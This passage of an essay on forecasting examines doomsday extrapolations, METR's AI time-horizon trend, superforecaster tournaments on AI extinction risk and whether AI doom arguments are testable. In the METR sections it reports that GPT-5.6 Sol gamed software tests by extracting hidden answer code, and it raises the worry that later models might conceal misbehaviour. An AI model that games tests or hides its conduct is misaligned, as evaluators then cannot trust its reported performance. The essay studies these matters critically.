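In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with the formula

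*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the population and *t* is the year. The formula typically missed the estimates by only about 7%. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population becomes infinite. That date is Friday 13 November 2026.

They had a theory as well as a curve. In exponential growth, the population grows by the same percentage every year. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed instead that people who can communicate work together against nature, so that a larger population grows by a larger percentage. If the growth rate is proportional to *N*, then

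d*N*/d*t* = *cN*², which gives *N* = 1/(*c*(*t*₀ − *t*)),

and the population is infinite at *t*₀. (Their exponent of 0.99 is very close to the 1 in this version.) Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would have taken about 34 years, and the one after that about 17.

| Start of year | Formula | Actual population, approximately |
|---|---|---|
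| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The forecast looked too cautious for more than thirty years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. It then quickly fell below the prediction, and the date has now passed.

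People began having fewer children, from about five per woman in 1960 to a little over two now. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%, whereas the formula required 14% in 2020. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as the breaking of a loop in which more people produced better technology, which supported more people. Technology kept improving, but richer and better educated people chose smaller families.

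A demographer could have seen the weakness in 1960. Birth rates had already fallen in one country after another as it industrialised. A United Nations projection from 1958, built up from births and deaths, gave about 6.3 billion people for 2000, much closer to the actual figure than the formula's 6.9 billion. Von Foerster and his colleagues defended the curve by pointing out, correctly, that technology had always kept up with the number of people to feed, but that fact wasn't enough to support it.

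They gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, which assumes that the curve has the right shape. They also pointed out that they were extrapolating just 4% beyond their data, 69 years compared with nearly two thousand. But the extrapolation was short only in time, because the population was supposed to go from under 3 billion to infinity over those 69 years. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

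In fairness, they said only that this would happen if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and they wanted people to control that growth. The conditional claim may well be correct, but they couldn't tell from the data whether population would keep growing that way.

### A trend that lasted

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says Moore's law has held for more than 50 years. The growth did continue, but not at the original rate, and in 1975 Moore changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 chip had 80 billion in 2022, which is about 25 doublings in 51 years. Extending the yearly doubling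 from the 60 or so components of 1965 would have produced a forecast for 2022 that was roughly a hundred million times too high.

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing for reasons that engineers understood. Transistors began far larger than atoms, so there was plenty of room to shrink them, and smaller ones worked in much the same way. Shrinking them also made each one cheaper, which increased sales and helped pay for the next factory. Chip companies also planned around the forecast that growth would continue, which helped make it come true.

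Chip speeds also rose for decades, but they levelled off around 2005. Engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, so faster chips overheated. In 2000, charts of transistor counts and chip speeds would have looked equally reliable. Only knowledge of the physics could have shown that speed was close to its limit.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The human time is a measure of difficulty, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

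METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can mark automatically. For most tasks it hires professionals and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

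*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.86. It would succeed on about 80% of two-hour tasks and 23% of forty-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is roughly the gap that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found for real models.

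A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR first measured it. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. In January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. Later estimates are about four months, the figure also given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

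In May 2026 METR published a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic. A working month (about 167 hours) is log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings beyond 16 hours, and a working year is about 7. This table treats 16 hours as the exact value in May.

| Doubling time | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
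| 89 days | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| About 4 months | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 131 days | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 196 days | March 2028 | February 2030 |

The dates for a working month already differ by a year, and those for a working year by two. The 89-day rate may reflect a real acceleration, but it comes from only a few models and is sensitive to the choice of tasks. The January revision changed both the tasks and the testing software. It cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, as estimates for some older models fell and those for some newer ones rose. METR attributes the changed estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random variation in the runs.

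### Beyond the longest task

The starting point is as uncertain as the rate. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the May measurement. If the true value was 55 hours and doubles every 89 days, the horizon passed a working month in September 2026. If it was 8.5 hours and doubles every 196 days, the horizon won't reach that length until August 2028.

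METR warns that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, and none is longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). A forecast of a 167-hour horizon therefore extends the trend to tasks more than five times longer than any METR had used. The human times for long tasks are also partly guesses, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

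Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting faults in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The lower figure is almost four doublings short of a working month, while the higher one is well past it. METR considered neither figure reliable.

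METR has since added much longer tasks. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities needed for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR still finds exponential growth in some abilities, but models are weaker on work that requires judgment.

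Forecasting catastrophe from this chart requires assuming that the trend will continue, that a longer horizon means more ability in real work, and that such ability will lead to disaster. Evidence for one of these assumptions does little to support the others.

### Will the line continue?

The best argument that the trend will continue is its record since 2019. *How to game the METR plot* discusses how few tasks some of the estimates rest on, and a commenter replied that one noisy measurement matters less than six years of growth and similar trends in other data. METR also found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the shape von Foerster used.

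METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no slowing and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling, but they don't rule one out. A horizon that was going to level off at 1,000 hours would be only 1.6% below its initial exponential curve when it reached 16 hours. With a ceiling of 100 hours, which would stop it from ever reaching a working month, it would be 16% below. METR's margins of error are about a factor of two, so its results could not have revealed either ceiling.

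On Norton's theory, the forecaster needs to know what is driving the growth. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic develops its models. Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmark tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck.

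This is the right kind of evidence because it is about the process behind the trend. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR expects no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR isn't confident of this because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the trend depends on investors, who can't keep increasing their spending at that rate forever.

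A company whose models help build better models has something like the loop in the 1960 forecast. Alexander suggested in 2019 that AI might restart that loop by letting people turn money into researchers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He also lists ways this could fail, such as an unexpected bottleneck or a decision to stop. The population loop failed because extra wealth stopped leading to extra children, and the AI loop could fail similarly if extra computing power stopped leading to better research ideas.

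### From test tasks to real work

An AI system's test scores can rise without the system becoming much more useful. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that none of them involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and that very few penalize mistakes. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether a system is reliable, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of current systems. METR accepts many of these limits. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Time horizons also vary by subject.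 METR (2026) estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen.

The strongest evidence of a gap comes from AI companies' records of their own work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these records to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI one.

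Part of the gap comes from how people measure time. METR's professionals are new to each task, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied at OpenAI, the remaining gap would be only about threefold.

It matters a great deal whether the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months each, real work would follow the chart about 20 months late. METR's finding that horizons in other subjects are growing in a similar way supports the view that the gap is constant. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, real work may never follow the chart. But a few months at one company is a very short record, so Naam's warning about extrapolation also applies to his own trend.

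The November update reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Yet the staff rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models' judgment therefore seems to be improving, though Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

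### From ability to catastrophe

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that more capable AI systems create larger risks, because the progress that makes them better at programming might also make them better at deceiving people or copying themselves. Their diagram shows risk rising with capability, but they label it illustrative and say it isn't a forecast. Nobody could draw that curve from data, because no AI system has caused a catastrophe.

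Extrapolation can at most predict when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. Someone who expects disaster when the horizon reaches a working year still has to explain why it would happen then, rather than at a month or a century, which takes an argument about what such a system would do and whether people could stop it. In Carlsmith's original estimate, the probability of catastrophe would be below 8% even if very capable systems were certain to arrive.

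METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way, so greater ability doesn't automatically bring better conduct. But METR thinks its prompts may have affected how often models cheated, and the cheating was easy to see. It would be more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. A fall in detected cheating therefore wouldn't show by itself whether the danger was shrinking or growing.

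### Is doubting a trend also a forecast?

Someone who says that AI progress will stop next year is making a forecast and needs a fact about AI to support it, just as someone who expects progress to continue does. Marcus makes no forecast when he writes that "we don't know that the curves will keep going", because not knowing is compatible with either result. People who extrapolate often overlook this difference and reply that anyone who dismisses a trend is forecasting that it will break.

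A forecaster who doesn't know whether a trend will continue shouldn't plan as if it will stop. Over short periods, continuation is usually the better guess, and simple rules that extend a trend have often beaten individual forecasters. Confidence should fall as the trend is extended further. If, for illustration, each further doubling of AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete) had a 10% chance of not happening, the chance of reaching a working month would be about 70%, and a working year 48%. A forecaster can therefore expect the next few doublings and still doubt a forecast that requires twenty.

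A trend's recent success is also weak evidence about when it will end. Someone who rejected von Foerster's formula in 1960 because birth rates fall as countries grow richer would have had the right reason, but world population stayed above the formula's predictions for more than thirty years before falling below them.

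## What forecasters' records show about distant questions

When nobody can be sure how far a trend will continue, we can instead ask people who have forecast well before. Superforecasters have forecast well on short-range questions, such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get their forecasts of much more distant disasters. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, treats its results as "the gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but adds that they aren't necessarily correct.

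### The tournament of 2022

The tournament had 169 participants, but accounts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, yet its own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI. The two totals were evidently swapped, which makes it 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

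In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words.

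Because the organisers couldn't pay participants for being right about 2100, they paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve sooner, for arguments that improved other people's forecasts, and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. They also spent about six months writing definitions. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

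| Median probability of AI extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. Karger attributes the figures 1% and 6% to AI at one point in an interview, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause.

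The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times for 2030. But the two groups gave almost the same answer, about 0.004%, on extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, so the gap doesn't mean that experts exaggerate every small probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that they also gave similar answers on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. The groups agreed only where there was a good record to consult, as the restrictive view would predict.

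People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They might tend to expect disaster in general, which would be a reason to discount all their estimates. They might also believe, after careful thought, that civilisation is fragile, which bears on all three dangers.

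Despite the gap, the groups mostly agreed about where extra effort should go. When asked how to divide another $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Forecasters who give a low estimate of a risk can still think that people neglect it.

The form of the question changed the public's median enormously, but its effect on the tournament participants' answers is unclear. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected it to affect participants less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a small fraction of such a large effect could matter for an estimate as low as 0.38%.

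### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much, although the organisers paid people to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views because nobody would soon check the forecasts, which left little fear of embarrassment. They support this with their finding that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is weak evidence of bias, because someone who honestly expects the danger to arrive late in the century would produce the same pattern.

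Participants gave more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He wanted to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, but the organisers wanted attention spread over 59 questions. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causes; he referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Another participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

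The experts were also an unusual sample. According to figures that readers of the institute's announcement quoted from the full report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure is therefore the median of 29 people who chose to take part, not the view of AI researchers in general. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, since people may go to such meetups because they have studied the risk and found it serious.

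The institute asked some of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the tournament's results, he lowered it to between 20% and 25%, still far above either group's median.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Karger, Tetlock and others devised this method for questions whose answers will come too late to reward anyone, or will never come. Each participant gives her own forecast and also predicts what the other superforecasters and experts will say. She scores better the closer those predictions are to the others' actual forecasts, which the organisers can observe immediately and use in place of the unknown outcome.

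In a simple version, if *r* is her prediction of a group's median and *m* is the actual median, her penalty is

(*r* − *m*)².

This measure has the same form as the Brier score but uses the group's median forecast in place of the outcome, so organisers can calculate it the same day.

Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers should encourage accuracy, because careful people who can't confer have little to agree on except the truth. Suppose you offer two strangers a prize if they separately give the same height for the Eiffel Tower. Each will do best by estimating its real height, because the other will probably do the same. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who score well under this method also make more accurate short-range forecasts.

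But forecasters can also agree on a mistake. Suppose 99 out of 100 forecasters put a risk at 3%, and one correctly puts it at 0.01%. If she predicts that the others will say 3%, she scores exactly as well as they do. If she assumes that they have seen what she has, she gets the worst score. If everyone's answers and predictions were two percentage points too high, each person's *r* − *m* would be unchanged, and so would their score. A good reciprocal score shows that someone understands what a group believes, but it doesn't measure whether the group is right.

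The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores in the tournament gave low estimates for AI extinction by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. The second figure is lower than the median for all superforecasters, but it comes from only five people. If reciprocal scores did track accuracy about distant events, these figures would be a reason to lower one's estimate.

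There are other explanations, however. Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may know how their colleagues think.

People also tend to assume that others agree with them, and under a squared penalty this error lowers the scores of those with high estimates more. If a group's median is 3%, someone who predicts a median of 0% is off by 3 points and gets a penalty of 9, while someone who predicts 20% is off by 17 points and gets a penalty of 289. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' forecasts. They could have made this mistake whether or not they were right about AI.

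### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes for the tournament's shorter-range questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, counts 38 resolved questions out of 172, presumably treating parts of the original 59 as separate questions.

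Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
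| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every row, giving the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. The four results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. Someone who treats them as a single surprise should therefore favour the experts by a factor of only two to four. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

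On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

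The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

Yet individual participants failed to beat two rules that a computer could apply without knowing anything about the subject. One predicts that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule of no change suits such questions well. But it also gives every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero, and its record wouldn't reveal that error until one happened.

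Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggested that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Medians help because some errors cancel. If the right answer is 10 and three people say 4, 11 and 19, their median is off by only 1, even though two of them are badly wrong. When everyone errs in the same direction, as with the Olympiad, the errors don't cancel. The median forecast of AI extinction is therefore less affected by one person's odd opinion, but not by a mistake that most participants share.

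### From two years to eighty

The institute had hoped to use the resolved questions to judge whose long-range estimates deserve more trust. The correlations between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had all put AI extinction near 0.1%, or all near 5%, that would have been at least a hint about whom to trust.

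This result is weak evidence for or against a connection between forecasting skill and risk estimates. With 169 people, chance alone will often produce a correlation of up to about 0.15, so the study could have missed a real but modest connection. Luck in the accuracy scores makes such a connection even harder to detect. If half the variation in those scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14. The 38 questions also overlap in subject, so they provide less independent evidence about who is skilled.

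Even if the best forecasters had also given the lowest estimates, we could trust those estimates more only if the skill that helps someone predict the price of hydrogen two years ahead also helps her judge whether people could control a superintelligent system. Nobody has tested whether it does, because no forecasts about controlling such a system have ever resolved. When questions do resolve, scores still reveal errors about rare events slowly.

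Other forecasters with good records have given very different numbers. In the summer of 2022, users of Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 30%, while the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a similar event at 9%. Alexander suggests that Metaculus may attract people who already worry about such risks, which would explain the gap but wouldn't show which group was right.

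The superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of less than 10%, so they may also have underestimated future progress. This is a reasonable criticism of their views on AI progress, but it doesn't by itself discredit their 0.38% extinction estimate. That estimate also depends on whether advanced systems would turn against people and whether people could stop them, and high test scores provide little evidence about either.

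In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The median answer was 1% among the superforecasters who replied, up from 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption, and 6% among the AI experts, up from 2%. Taken at face value, these answers mean that the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters' even if everyone agreed that AGI was coming.

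The rise may be partly due to wording. As Hadshar quotes it, the follow-up question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% and 6%, the same as the new answers. The survey therefore can't show how much the arrival of AGI would change people's views on the risk of extinction from AI in particular.

The groups disagreed more about what AI would do to the economy than about when advanced AI would arrive. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this difference in growth forecasts helps to explain the disagreement about risk. Someone who expects institutions to absorb powerful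 technology gradually will expect less growth and more time to correct mistakes.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he says so, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one if he doesn't, since both groups thought it unlikely. Either result would be evidence about their judgment of AI progress over eight years, which is closer to the extinction question than hydrogen prices are, though still far from it.

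### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Evidence about long-range forecasting is scarce because researchers have to record the forecasts and then wait. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that in his earlier research on politics, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance for forecasts five years ahead. How quickly accuracy declines depends on the subject.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two parties compete for power in a country, and the chance that power changes hands in any year is *q*. Someone who predicts that today's governing party will be in power in *t* years is right with probability

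½ + ½(1 − 2*q*)^*t*.

If *q* is 10%, she is right 90% of the time about next year, 66% of the time about five years ahead, and 50% of the time about 25 years ahead, which is no better than chance. In the second country, where *q* is 1%, she is still right 80% of the time about 25 years ahead, because its politics change more slowly and not because she is more skilful there.

In a 2023 study, Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose these subjects because change in them is slow and rare, which gives forecasters a better chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as the time horizon grew on topics where expertise gave no advantage even in the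 short run.

These findings suggest that some people can say something useful about events 25 years away. The specialists probably succeeded partly because a nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, so someone who knows which countries have them has relevant evidence long before a bomb exists. Borders, by contrast, often change after revolutions or wars that surprise almost everyone.

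AI has something in common with both subjects. Data centres and chip factories take years to build, and a specialist can count them. But models can gain new abilities within months, and a loss of control might come as suddenly as a revolution. The nuclear forecasts covered many countries, of which some acquired weapons and most did not, so Tetlock and colleagues could compare the specialists' successes with their failures. Forecasts of extinction caused by AI concern a single event with no earlier cases, and the study offers no direct evidence about how accurately anyone would predict it.

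### What AI experts know and expect

AI experts may have no record of predicting catastrophes, and Field's survey suggests that many don't know the relevant arguments better than other people either. When he asked about several ideas from AI safety, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and a third had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The respondents least worried about catastrophe tended to know these ideas least well, while the most worried knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

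Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risks should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may help, but worry about AI could lead people to learn the concepts rather than the reverse, because those who already worry have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about 9% of his respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. The tournament also gives reason to doubt that explanation would bring agreement, since its superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments with experts and hardly changed their forecasts.

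Expert opinion is also hard to summarise in one figure. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone might think that the true risk is 1%, that most published figures are too high, and that 1% is enough to worry about.

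The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel that repeatedly forecasts AI progress. In 2026 the institute reported that, judging by recent results, the median expert was probably still underestimating how fast AI was improving, as the tournament's participants had in 2022. Because forecasters keep erring in the same direction, readers can partly correct for the error by expecting capable systems sooner than the median forecast. Readers can't correct forecasts of whether people will keep control of those systems this way, because there is no series of past results showing whether experts usually rate that danger too high or too low.

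## Whether present evidence can test claims about a remote catastrophe

Nobody can yet score forecasts about losing control of AI, so people have to test the arguments behind them instead. Some critics think this is impossible because the arguments imply that AI will behave reassuringly until it is too late, so nothing seen today could count against them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three critics founded an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer.

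Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers who train AI by anything like today's methods will get systems whose preferences differ greatly from people's, and that such systems, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Today's chatbots are mostly friendly, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider this poor evidence of the chatbots' preferences, because developers trained them until they talked that way.

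Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could explain away any good behaviour. A colleague who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence. The comparison is a little unfair, because we have long experience of colleagues, nearly all of whom could poison us and don't, but no such experience of AI systems that could get away with killing people. Still, they are right that a theory gains no support from behaviour if it would also have explained the opposite behaviour.

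### Empty predictions and late ones

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" rules out nothing. Other claims do rule things out, but the result comes too late to be much use. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley argued that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet and predicted that it would return around 1758, but he died in 1742. Astronomers could take his forecast seriously before the comet returned because it relied on Newton's theory of gravity, which they could check against the planets.

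A thousand years of people living safely alongside superintelligent AI would refute the claim that it would kill everyone, but that evidence would come late. Earlier evidence can bear on the claim if its premises also predict something sooner, as the premises of Halley's comet forecast did. Barnett and colleagues accept this standard, asking only for predictions about earlier systems and not for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence.

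Barnett and colleagues also argue that the evidence already counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They think the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AI plotting to kill everyone, but the millions who use it every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, rarely if ever do. This argument is hard to reconcile with their first complaint, that the theory can't be tested. If the theory predicts visible plots, people can test it and it is doing badly, but if it predicts that weak systems will behave well, the lack of plots doesn't count against it. Barnett and colleagues answer that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret their old claims when new evidence arrives or made them too vague to be proved wrong. The best example they give is that neither man predicted that AI with today's command of language would be so easy to make friendly.

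Part of the dispute is already testable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI system to evolution, which shaped people to survive and reproduce but left them with a love of ice cream that nobody could have foreseen. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only alter genes, which hold none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training an AI this way is more like raising a child, which has fairly predictable results. For example, someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

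If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, models should depart from their trained behavior in surprising ways more often as situations become less familiar, whereas on the opposing view training should closely determine behavior even in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can look for these departures in existing models, although the results would still leave open how a far more capable system would behave.

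A commenter on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to the demand for empirical evidence, saying that theoretical arguments count too. They do count, and the physicists at Los Alamos relied on theory to show that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. But those physicists could use measurements of how hot air loses energy, while the comparison with evolution has much less measurement to support it.

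### Testing by likelihood ratio

Few observations refute a theory outright, but many make it more or less probable. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis made it likelier than the rival did. If *H* is the hypothesis and *E* is the evidence, then

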